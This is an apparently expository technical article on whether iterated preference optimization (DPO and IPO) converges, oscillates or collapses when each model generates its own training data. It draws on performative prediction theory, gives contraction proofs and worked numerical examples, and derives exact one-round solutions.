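# Stability of iterated preference optimization when training data depends on the model

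## The training loop and how the model changes its own data

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. A judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The simplest version trains once on a fixed collection of comparisons. In iterated preference optimization, each newly trained model writes new responses, a judge compares them, and developers train the next model on those comparisons.

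Ordinary training finds the model that best fits a fixed dataset. In iterated training, the dataset changes whenever the model does, so a model that fits the last batch well may be a poor fit for the batch it produces next. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as a dynamical system in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They prove that the sequence of models settles under some training settings, while under others it oscillates or ends up giving nearly all its probability to a single response.

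### One round, step by step

1. The developers choose a set of prompts.
2. The current model writes two or more responses to each prompt.
3. A judge compares the responses. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a network trained to score responses), another language model, or the model under training.
4. An optimizer adjusts the model's weights so that winners become more probable and losers less so.
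5. The updated model replaces the old one as the writer of responses, and the next round starts.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral AI followed these steps for a family of small open-weight models. The current model writes two responses per prompt, and a separate reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss weights both responses by that probability instead of treating one as the winner and the other as the loser. Any response that falls into an endless loop loses automatically. A more recent research recipe, *AERO* (2026), draws 20 responses per prompt from the latest model in every round and sends only the comparisons on which its reward models disagree to a more reliable and more expensive judge.

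Rounds vary greatly in length. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this range with s, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. At s = 1, training is fully online, and every update uses responses from the newest model. If s is infinite, training is offline, and the starting model generates all the responses before training begins. Iterated training in the usual sense lies in between, with a full pass over a batch before each refresh.

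### Policies, preferences and the two losses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x, so it can be treated as a policy, written π(y | x). Training penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different.

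For one prompt with K candidate responses, the preference matrix P is a K × K table of the judge's pairwise preferences. The entry P_ij is the probability that the judge prefers response i to response j, so P_ij + P_ji = 1 and every diagonal entry is 1/2. This definition allows a cycle in which response 1 usually beats 2, 2 usually beats 3, and 3 usually beats 1.

The Bradley-Terry model does rule it out. It assumes that each response has a fixed score r and that only the difference in scores matters:

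$$P_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Score differences add along a chain. If response A beats B in 80% of comparisons and B beats C in 80%, then under the model A must beat C in about 94%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this assumption. The older approach fits a reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to maximize the expected reward minus a coefficient times the KL penalty. The best policy for that objective has a known form: the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of reward over coefficient. Rafailov and colleagues turn the relation around and write the reward in terms of the policy. The awkward normalizing constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and what remains is a loss that needs no reward model. It depends on a margin,

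$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. The margin measures how much more strongly the policy favors the winner over the loser than the reference does. The DPO loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{h}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

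with D the dataset of comparisons and 𝔼 the average over it.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a weakness in this loss. If a response wins every comparison in the data, which happens easily when each pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, and no finite margin minimizes it. The policy then runs away from the reference however heavy the penalty. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the plain probability of winning and drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. Its loss gives the margin a finite target:

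$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\left(h - \frac{\beta}{2}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The IPO loss penalizes a margin above β/2 as much as a margin equally far below it. It also has an exact solution for the policy at the end of a round, so IPO is the easier of the two to analyze over many rounds.

The literature uses β for two reciprocal quantities. In both formulas above, as in Chen and colleagues, β is an inverse temperature. The KL penalty has weight 1/β, so a larger β lets one round push harder toward preferred responses. In the DPO paper and in most code, "beta" is the penalty weight, so a larger value holds the policy closer to the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call the penalty weight τ, while Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, use τ for its reciprocal. The β in the formulas above equals 1 divided by the penalty weight. The training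 library EasyDeL has a default penalty weight of 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10. A comment in the code of the chip company Cerebras gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range, which corresponds to β between 2 and 10.

EasyDeL uses one beta setting for both losses, but the same value affects them differently. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability, a judge prefers the first 80% of the time, and β = 10. The IPO loss is then smallest at a margin of 3, which makes the first response about 20 times as probable as the second. The DPO loss is smallest at a margin of about 13.9, or odds of roughly a million to one. In practice, rounds usually stop well short of the minimum, so β better describes how strongly a round pushes the model than how far the model moves.

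### Three channels from the model to its data

A model can influence its successors' training in three ways, and a given method may allow all of them or none.

The sampling channel concerns which responses get compared. A judge can rank only what is on the table, and responses that the model has stopped writing drop out of the data. Chen and colleagues measure the channel's strength by the on-policy share λ, the fraction of sampled responses that come from the current policy π_t, with the rest coming from a fixed source π_0:

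$$\mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

The judge channel is open when the judge changes with the model. This happens when the model grades its own responses and the grading copy is updated along with the writing copy, or when developers retrain a reward model on comparisons of the policy's outputs. The channel is partly open in *AERO*. *AERO* uses reward models to label many of the pairs that train the policy, but it never trains the reward models on those labels, because they would then be learning from their own predictions.

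A fixed judge closes this channel, but the choice of judge still matters. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) compares runs of an iterated method on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different judges. The run judged by GPT-4o gained 13.6 points of win rate against GPT-4o, while the run judged by a larger Llama model gained 8.4. The runs may differ in more than the judge, because the study did not record the source of one set of reference responses in the Llama-judged run.

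The inheritance channel covers what the next round receives from the last besides data: its starting weights and its reference policy. It affects the data with a delay, by changing which model will write the following batch. Chen and colleagues describe the reference with a refresh weight α:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$$

At α = 0 the reference never moves, and at α = 1 it is always the latest model. The starting weights do not appear in this formula. In the idealized theory they make no difference, because each round finds the exact minimum of its loss. A real round is often one pass over the data at a small learning rate, so the model stays close to its starting weights. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of DPO on one preference objective after another, each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and uses that same model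 as its reference.

| Method | Sampling channel | Judge channel | Inheritance channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Closed | Closed | Closed, since there is only one round |
| Iterated DPO | Open | Closed with a fixed outside judge | Weights usually carry over; the reference may stay fixed or follow the model |
| Online IPO | Open at every update | Closed | Weights carry over; the reference stays fixed |
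| Self-rewarding training | Open | Open | Weights usually carry over; practice on the reference varies |

Methods labeled "iterated DPO" vary the most. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain features inside neural networks, runs two rounds and uses the first-round model both to build the second dataset and as the reference for the second round. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in some runs and updated it along with the model that generates responses in others. Self-judged training also varies. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the model's own judgments as labels over several passes but keeps the reference fixed at the initial model.

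Online IPO is the simplest case to analyze theoretically. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the static data in the IPO loss with samples from the current policy, labeled by a separately trained preference model. The update does not differentiate through the sampling step, so it improves the policy on the current responses without accounting for the different responses the changed policy will write. Iterated DPO and the repeated retraining studied in the theory of performative prediction leave out this effect too.

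### Why developers iterate

Offline preference data matches the policy less closely as training changes the policy. In the original DPO pipeline, the fine-tuned starting model writes the responses, so the data and policy match on the first update. Many other datasets don't match the policy even then. The offline DPO stage of the open model Olmo 3 includes 125,000 pairs in which one outside model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Such data can still work well. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a large quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses was critical to the model's gains. But as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the policy eventually writes text that looks nothing like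 the training pairs, and the loss then corrects choices that no longer come up when the model writes.

The best evidence for fresh data comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, because they varied the refresh interval while starting every run from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even occasional refreshes seem to give most of the benefit. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares responses with a baseline's, the length-adjusted win rate was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline DPO, 81.6% with a refresh every 10 updates and 83.1% after fully online DPO. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to 58.9% with a refresh every 100 updates, which was no worse than with fully online training.

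*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar result in multilingual training. Preference pairs written by the model being trained improved it in 10 of 14 settings, while pairs from another model added at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *CroCo* attributes the gap to which model wrote the pairs, but the pairs may also have differed in quality.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why fresh data can help so much. The explanation is based on coverage, which is how well the sampled responses represent those the ideal policy would write. Each sufficiently large batch moves the policy closer to the ideal, the improved policy samples more informative responses, and the next batch corrects it further. To reach an error of ε, the online learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), while an offline learner needs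 a number proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000.

The proof assumes a fixed Bradley-Terry judge, a fixed reference policy, and an ideal policy that the model can represent. Under these assumptions, training converges to the same policy whatever the model samples, and sampling affects only how fast it gets there. When the assumptions don't hold, fresh data can change which policy training reaches.

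Fresh data can also make a fixed judge less accurate. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model as the judge and found that its version of DPO did consistently better offline than online. As the policy changed, its responses became less like the judge's training data, and the labels got worse. The study suggests updating the judge as the policy changes, which would open the judge channel.

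### What it means to converge, oscillate or decline

Training converges if the policies π_1, π_2, π_3 and so on approach a single policy that another round would return unchanged. In performative prediction, such a policy is called performatively stable. Convergence does not guarantee good or varied responses, since the policies can converge to one that puts all its probability on a single response. Chen and colleagues count a policy as collapsed to within ε once its most likely response has a probability of at least 1 − ε.

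Training oscillates if the policy keeps moving back and forth or around a cycle without approaching a limit. This can happen even when a stable policy exists, because the updates can push the model away from that policy whenever it gets close.

Decline means that a named score is lower after a later round than after an earlier one. Convergence and oscillation describe the policy itself rather than a measurement of it, so they cannot be inferred directly from a decline, nor a decline from them. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of iterated DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 10, using each round's policy as the next reference. Performance peaked after the second round and fell after the third. Three scores cannot show whether the policy had begun to oscillate, was converging to something worse, or was moving steadily in one direction past the highest-scoring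 point.

A flat score is also hard to interpret, because a policy could rotate among three kinds of response that each beat the baseline equally often without changing its win rate. Scores also depend on the judge. The same online DPO model won 83.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons with one version of GPT-4 as the judge and 60.1% with GPT-4o. Published scores can also omit a decline. Lanchantin and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts, which is a sensible way to choose a model to release but doesn't show what happened to the policy after that checkpoint.

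## When repeated retraining settles: the theory of performative prediction

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Such predictions are called performative because making them changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of models retrained on data that the previous model helped to produce. Iterated preference optimization is one case, where the deployed model is the policy and the data are comparisons between responses the policy generated.

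### The framework

The theory describes a model by its parameters θ, a list of d numbers. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a data point z. The distribution of z depends on which model is deployed, and the distribution map D gives the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying θ. The same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of what came before it.

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on its own data:

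$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model θ_PS satisfies a different condition:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\varphi)$$

An optimal model is one that no other candidate outperforms when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. The model θ_PS is stable if, on the data θ_PS produces, no candidate fits better than θ_PS does.

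Repeated retraining fits a new model to the last model's data, deploys it, and starts again:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\varphi)$$

A model is stable if G returns it unchanged. For iterated DPO with a fixed judge, z is a prompt with a winning and a losing response. If the reference policy changes with the model, z can also include the reference's log-probabilities for the two responses, which keeps the loss function the same from round to round.

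### Three assumptions and a contraction

Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence from three assumptions, each with its own constant.

- Strong convexity, γ: seen as a function of the parameters, the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ in every direction. It therefore has one minimum, with walls of a certain steepness around it.
- Smoothness in the data, κ: if a data point moves by one unit, the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to the parameters) changes by at most κ.
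- A Lipschitz distribution map, with sensitivity L: if two models are a distance r apart, their data distributions are at most Lr apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

Together these give a bound on how far apart two retrained models can be:

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \rho\,\|\theta-\theta'\|, \qquad \rho = \frac{L\kappa}{\gamma}$$

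For the proof, take two deployed models θ and θ', and let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ') be the models that retraining makes from them. Write g_θ(φ) for the average gradient at φ on the data from θ.

1. The model a minimizes the loss on the data from θ, and the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, so g_θ(b)·(b − a) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².
2. The model b minimizes the loss on the data from θ', so a small step from b toward a cannot lower that loss. Hence g_θ'(b)·(b − a) ≤ 0.
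3. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives (g_θ(b) − g_θ'(b))·(b − a) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².
4. The two gradients in that difference are taken at the same point b and differ only through the data. The data differ by at most L‖θ − θ'‖, so the gradients differ by at most κL‖θ − θ'‖.
5. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths. So γ‖b − a‖² ≤ κL‖θ − θ'‖·‖b − a‖, and dividing by γ‖b − a‖ gives the bound.

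If ρ is below 1, retraining is a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. Cutting the initial distance by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 10 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 66 rounds at ρ = 0.9 and nearly 700 at ρ = 0.99. A loop can therefore satisfy the convergence condition and still be far from its limit after the few rounds of a typical preference-training run.

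Changing the units of the parameters does not change ρ. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that doubling every parameter halves the sensitivity but also changes κ and γ in a way that offsets this.

### One number, five outcomes

The smallest example has a single parameter. Suppose the model predicts a number θ, and deploying it produces data with mean m + eθ. The constant m is the part of the data that the model doesn't influence, and e is the strength of the feedback. Under squared loss the best prediction is the mean, so each round gives

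$$\theta_{\text{next}} = m + e\,\theta$$

For squared loss, κ and γ are equal and the sensitivity is |e|, so ρ = |e|. If e is not 1, the only stable model is θ* = m/(1 − e), and each round of retraining multiplies the difference θ − θ* by e. The table uses m = 1 and starts from θ = 0.

| Feedback e | Successive models | Stable model | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | Settles from one side |
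| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.67 | Settles, overshooting each time |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | Alternates forever |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | None | Grows at a steady rate |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | −5 | Diverges |

With e = 0.5, retraining settles at 2m, twice the value the data would have without the model, so the model still influences its data after convergence. With e = −1 or e = 1.2, a stable model exists, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

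Because ρ depends only on the absolute value of e, it does not distinguish between two kinds of failure. With negative feedback, retraining overshoots the stable model, as can happen when a forecast of an empty road draws drivers to it. With positive feedback, retraining keeps pushing the model further in the same direction, as can happen when a platform displays the videos it expects people to watch. The difference matters when each round moves the model only a fraction η of the way to the new best fit, as is usually the case in language-model training. Each round then multiplies the distance from θ* by 1 − η(1 − e). At e = −1, half-steps reach the stable model in a single round. At e = 1.2, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2η, which is above 1 for any positive η, so smaller steps only slow the divergence.

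Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove the general version for gradient descent, where each round takes one gradient step on the current model's data. A suitable step size always gives convergence when ρ is below 1, provided the stable model is not at the edge of the allowed set. When ρ is 1 or above, no choice of step sizes works for some problems. They also compare deploying after every update with deploying after many, which is what the refresh interval controls in online DPO. Both converge when ρ is below 1. In their experiments, frequent deployment generally did better than infrequent deployment when the feedback was weak and worse when it was strong.

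A penalty on large parameters can also restore convergence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a term δθ² to the squared loss and shows that retraining then converges exactly when |e| < 1 + δ. With e = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the distance to the penalized problem's stable model is multiplied by 0.8 each round. But that model is about 3.3m, whereas the original problem's stable model is −5m. Hardt shows how to recover the original stable model from the penalized one when the feedback is affine, as it is here. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful stable models. The nearest counterpart in preference optimization is the KL penalty toward a fixed reference, where a heavier penalty may likewise make training settle, but not at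 a stable point of the unpenalized loop.

### What fails without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each assumption, so none of the three can simply be dropped.

Without strong convexity, even very weak feedback can cause permanent oscillation. In their example, the loss is κyθ with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes y equal to Lθ. The stable model is 0. But if θ starts out positive, y is positive and retraining gives −1. Retraining from −1 then gives 1, and the model keeps alternating between the two, however small L is. This happens because the loss is linear in θ and has no curvature to limit how far the minimizer moves, so a tiny change in the data can send it from one end of the range to the other. The DPO loss is close to this case. It is convex in the margin but flattens as the margin grows, so no single strong convexity constant γ holds for all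 margins.

Smoothness in the data rules out losses whose gradient jumps when the data change slightly. In the counterexample, retraining with a heavily weighted loss that has a kink makes the model alternate between 2 and −1/(2L), again for any positive sensitivity.

The distribution map can jump too. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. No stable model exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Such jumps are common, because people often act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites Wisconsin schools, where students received extra help if their predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. Their graduation rate jumped at that cutoff. In preference optimization, a judge that always picks the higher-scoring response can create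 a similar jump if a small change in the policy reverses the order of two scores.

Neural networks violate the first assumption because their loss is not convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data distribution depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This suits language models, since two sets of weights that give every response the same probability produce the same comparisons. Hardt also works with prediction functions. One can derive a convergence condition for iterated IPO similarly, with the policy in place of θ. These results still assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss in each round.

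### Why a stable model need not be a good one

Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models can differ, using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + (μ + eθ)X, so a forecast further from 1/2 makes the coin more predictable. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − e), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2e).

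With μ = 0.2 and e = 0.25, the stable model forecasts 77% heads when X = +1, and heads comes up 77% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.179. The optimal model forecasts 90% heads, and heads comes up only 80% of the time, yet its error is lower, at 0.170, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A single round of retraining would lower that forecast to 80%, which better fits the data the optimal model produces.

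The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways of lowering performative risk: learning, which fits the current data better, and steering, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. Repeated retraining uses only learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare its stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it.

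In the worst case, a stable model can have the highest performative risk. Farina and Perdomo mention such results, and we can produce one by changing the scalar example slightly. If we set m = 0, so that the data sit at z = eθ, and use the loss θ²/2 − θz, the best reply is still eθ, so with e = 0.75 retraining converges to 0. But the performative risk is θ²/2 − eθ², or −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Under the loss (θ − z)²/2, retraining would take the same steps to the same point, but 0 would be the best model. The two losses differ only by z²/2, which is constant within each round because the data are fixed, but which depends on the choice of model because the model changes the data. DPO has a similar limitation. Its loss depends on which response won and on the policy's probabilities, but not on how good the two responses were, so a policy can be stable while both responses in every pair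 are poor.

Weak feedback limits the gap between stable and optimal models. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model lies within 2L·ℓ_z/γ of every optimal one, where ℓ_z is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. They also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, who respond by adjusting features such as their number of open credit lines. In a version with two features, retraining settled close to the optimum when sensitivity was low and oscillated when it was high.

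### Above the threshold: hardness and mixtures

Stable models often exist even when retraining does not converge to them. Whatever the size of ρ, a stable model exists if the parameters lie in a closed, bounded and convex set, the loss is continuous and convex, and the map is Lipschitz. Another procedure might find it where retraining fails.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-hard when ρ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, so an efficient general procedure is unlikely to exist. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient method for finding one. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is among the hardest of them. The problem remains hard even with a quadratic loss, an affine distribution map and every parameter confined to the range from 0 to 1. The scalar example at e = 1.2 is easier because its stable model is m/(1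 − e). An affine problem with many unbounded parameters is also easier, since it is a system of linear equations. The difficulty arises when many parameters influence one another and each may be at a limit.

The threshold is sharp, but its position depends on the precision required. For a tolerance ε, the proof covers values of ρ up to 1 + ε/0.0147, or about 1.07 for a tolerance of 0.001. If ρ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly ε⁴, Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε). They also prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that any method needs exponentially many retraining steps in the worst case. These are worst-case results, so a particular preference-training problem with ρ above 1 may still be easy.

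Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by allowing the solution to be a mixture of models, one of which is drawn at random for each use. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They find a stable mixture using no-regret algorithms. The regret of a sequence of models is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. With a no-regret algorithm, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, even if each round's data depend on the model just chosen.

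By their theorem, the uniform mixture of the models from all T rounds is stable to within the regret divided by T, for any distribution map, including one with jumps. On the mixture's own data, its average loss minus that of any rival equals the same difference on the observed samples plus sampling noise that averages to zero. The difference on the samples is at most the regret divided by T, by the definition of regret. Online gradient descent shrinks this bound in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses and roughly as 1/T for strongly convex losses.

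The theorem does not cover ordinary repeated retraining, which uses only the latest model's data. In the scalar example with e = −1 and m = 1, retraining alternates between 0 and 1. The model 0 produces data around 1 and the model 1 produces data around 0, so each misses by a full unit, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would miss by only half a unit. The mixture of the two is therefore unstable. Retraining on all the data collected so far satisfies the theorem when the loss is strongly convex. On the threshold problem above, which has no stable model, that procedure predicts the average of all past outcomes and approaches 1/2. By contrast, developers usually run iterated DPO by training on only the newest batch and releasing the last model.

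Convexity is still necessary. Suppose that deploying a model θ between 0 and 1 puts all the data at z = θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². Each model then has the highest possible loss on its own data. For every mixture of models, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 would have a loss at least 1/4 lower on the same data.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows how to find a stable mixture with about d log(1/ε) deployments, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the earlier method needs a number polynomial in 1/ε. Each deployment yields an estimate of the average gradient on the model's own data. The algorithm uses this gradient to rule out part of the parameter space, then picks the next model from what remains. After the last deployment, it computes the mixture's weights. A lower bound shows that no method can do much better at high precision.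 Small problems require far fewer deployments than before, but for a language model with 8 billion parameters, d log(1/ε) runs to tens of billions of deployments, so the method is impractical for training one.

The same work shows that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single model that is stable to within ε. The mixture must meet a slightly stronger condition, stated in terms of gradients, which the algorithm's output can satisfy. Averaging introduces an error proportional to (Lκ − γ) times the spread of the mixture. When ρ is at most 1, this error is zero or negative, so the average is no less stable than the mixture. When ρ is above 1, the error can be positive and the guarantee no longer holds.

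### Data that depend on earlier models

Real data often depend on more than the latest model. A listener's taste in music reflects years of recommendations, and a pool of comparisons may contain responses from every earlier round. In an extension by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, the distribution moves only part of the way toward the one that the current model would bring about:

$$D_t = (1-w)\,D_{t-1} + w\,D(\theta_t)$$

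In the scalar example, this gives the same equation as incomplete rounds, with w in place of η. Old data therefore damp oscillation but only slow divergence. Farina and Perdomo's first result extends to data that depend on the whole history in any way, but its guarantee is then weaker. The models' average loss over the whole run is close to that of the best single model on the same data, but the models may never stop changing. Data also depend on history when developers retrain a reward model on the policy's outputs, since its labels then depend on policies from earlier rounds.

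Hardt applies the theory to language models that learn to imitate a mixture of real text and text from the latest model. Each round multiplies the distance from the real distribution by λ, the share of generated text. With 90% generated text, about 12% of the initial error remains after 20 rounds. If developers instead keep all the text in one growing pool, and 10% of each addition is real, the error falls only as the number of rounds to the power −0.1, and about half of it remains after 1,000 rounds. At λ = 1, with no real text, the idealized model doesn't change. Preference training differs here because the judge's choices push the policy in every round, even when the policy generated all the responses.

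## How one round's result depends on the responses sampled

How far a judge's choices move the policy in one round depends on which responses the judge compares. To isolate that effect, suppose one prompt has K candidate responses, and both responses in every pair are drawn independently from a sampling distribution μ that gives each response i a positive probability μ_i. Assume also that there are enough comparisons for noise to vanish and that the optimizer reaches the exact minimum of the loss. The trained policy then depends only on the preference matrix P, the reference policy, β and μ.

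### The exact solution for IPO

It helps to describe the policy by one number per response,

$$\theta_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}$$

which measures how much training has raised response i relative to the reference. The margin between responses i and j is β(θ_i − θ_j), so up to a constant factor the IPO loss is

$$\sum_{i,j}\mu_i\,\mu_j\,P_{ij}\left(\theta_i-\theta_j-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

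Each pair of different responses appears twice in the sum, once with each response as the winner. Setting the derivative with respect to θ_i to zero and using P_ij + P_ji = 1 gives

$$\sum_j \mu_j\left[\theta_i-\theta_j-\left(P_{ij}-\tfrac12\right)\right]=0$$

The terms in θ_j add up to the same constant for every i, and adding a constant to every θ leaves the policy unchanged. Up to that constant, θ_i is the sum of P_ij μ_j over all j, written (Pμ)_i. The solution is therefore

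$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref},i}\,\exp\big(\beta\,(P\mu)_i\big)$$

Chen and colleagues base their analysis on this formula. The quantity (Pμ)_i is response i's average win rate against an opponent drawn from μ, and sampling affects the IPO solution only through these averages.

### The condition for DPO

In the same notation, the DPO loss is the sum of −μ_i μ_j P_ij log σ(θ_i − θ_j). In general it has no closed-form solution, but Chen and colleagues prove that exactly one policy minimizes it. That policy satisfies a first-order condition for every response i:

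$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)=\sum_j \mu_j\,P_{ij}$$

The left side is the average win rate that a Bradley-Terry model with scores θ would predict for the response, and the right side is its actual average win rate. DPO therefore reproduces every response's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular response.

The left side increases with θ_i, so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher θ. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) and point out that IPO ranks responses by the same average, which social choice theory calls the normalized Borda count. However, the slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the gap in θ between two responses is at least four times as large under DPO as under IPO.

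Both rankings are based on the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that training can raise the probability of one response relative to another and still leave it the less probable of the two. If the reference is uniform, ranking responses by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by their probability under the policy.

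### A response that beats every rival and still loses

Consider three responses, a uniform reference, β = 5 and the preference matrix

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.6&0.6\\0.4&0.5&0.9\\0.4&0.1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Response 1 beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. The table gives the solutions under two sampling distributions, with responses 1, 2 and 3 in order.

| Sampling μ | Average win rates | IPO policy | DPO policy |
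|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.57, 0.60, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.47, 0.13 | 0.32, 0.67, 0.002 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.52, 0.46, 0.38 | 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 | 0.74, 0.22, 0.04 |

Under uniform sampling, response 2 comes first because it beats response 3 in 90% of comparisons and a third of its opponents are response 3. The average win rate of response 1 minus that of response 2 is 0.1μ_1 + 0.1μ_2 − 0.3μ_3, which is positive exactly when response 3 makes up less than a quarter of the samples. Changing how often the worst response is sampled can therefore change which response comes first, even though the judge's preferences stay the same.

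### When sampling has no effect on DPO

Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO solution is the same for every μ if and only if a Bradley-Terry model fits P exactly.

1. Suppose P_ij = σ(r_i − r_j) for some scores r. Setting θ = r then makes the predicted and actual win rates equal for every pair. The first-order condition holds whatever the weights μ, and since the solution is unique, sampling cannot change it.
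2. Conversely, suppose one θ satisfies the condition for every μ. Choose a μ that puts almost all its probability on responses i and j, half on each. In the limit, the condition reduces to P_ij = σ(θ_i − θ_j). The same argument works for every pair, so θ is a set of Bradley-Terry scores for P.

When the model fits, the policy still determines which pairs appear in the next batch, but the retrained policy does not depend on them. The effective sensitivity of the sampling channel is then zero, so with a fixed judge and a fixed reference, exact DPO would reach its stable policy in the first round.

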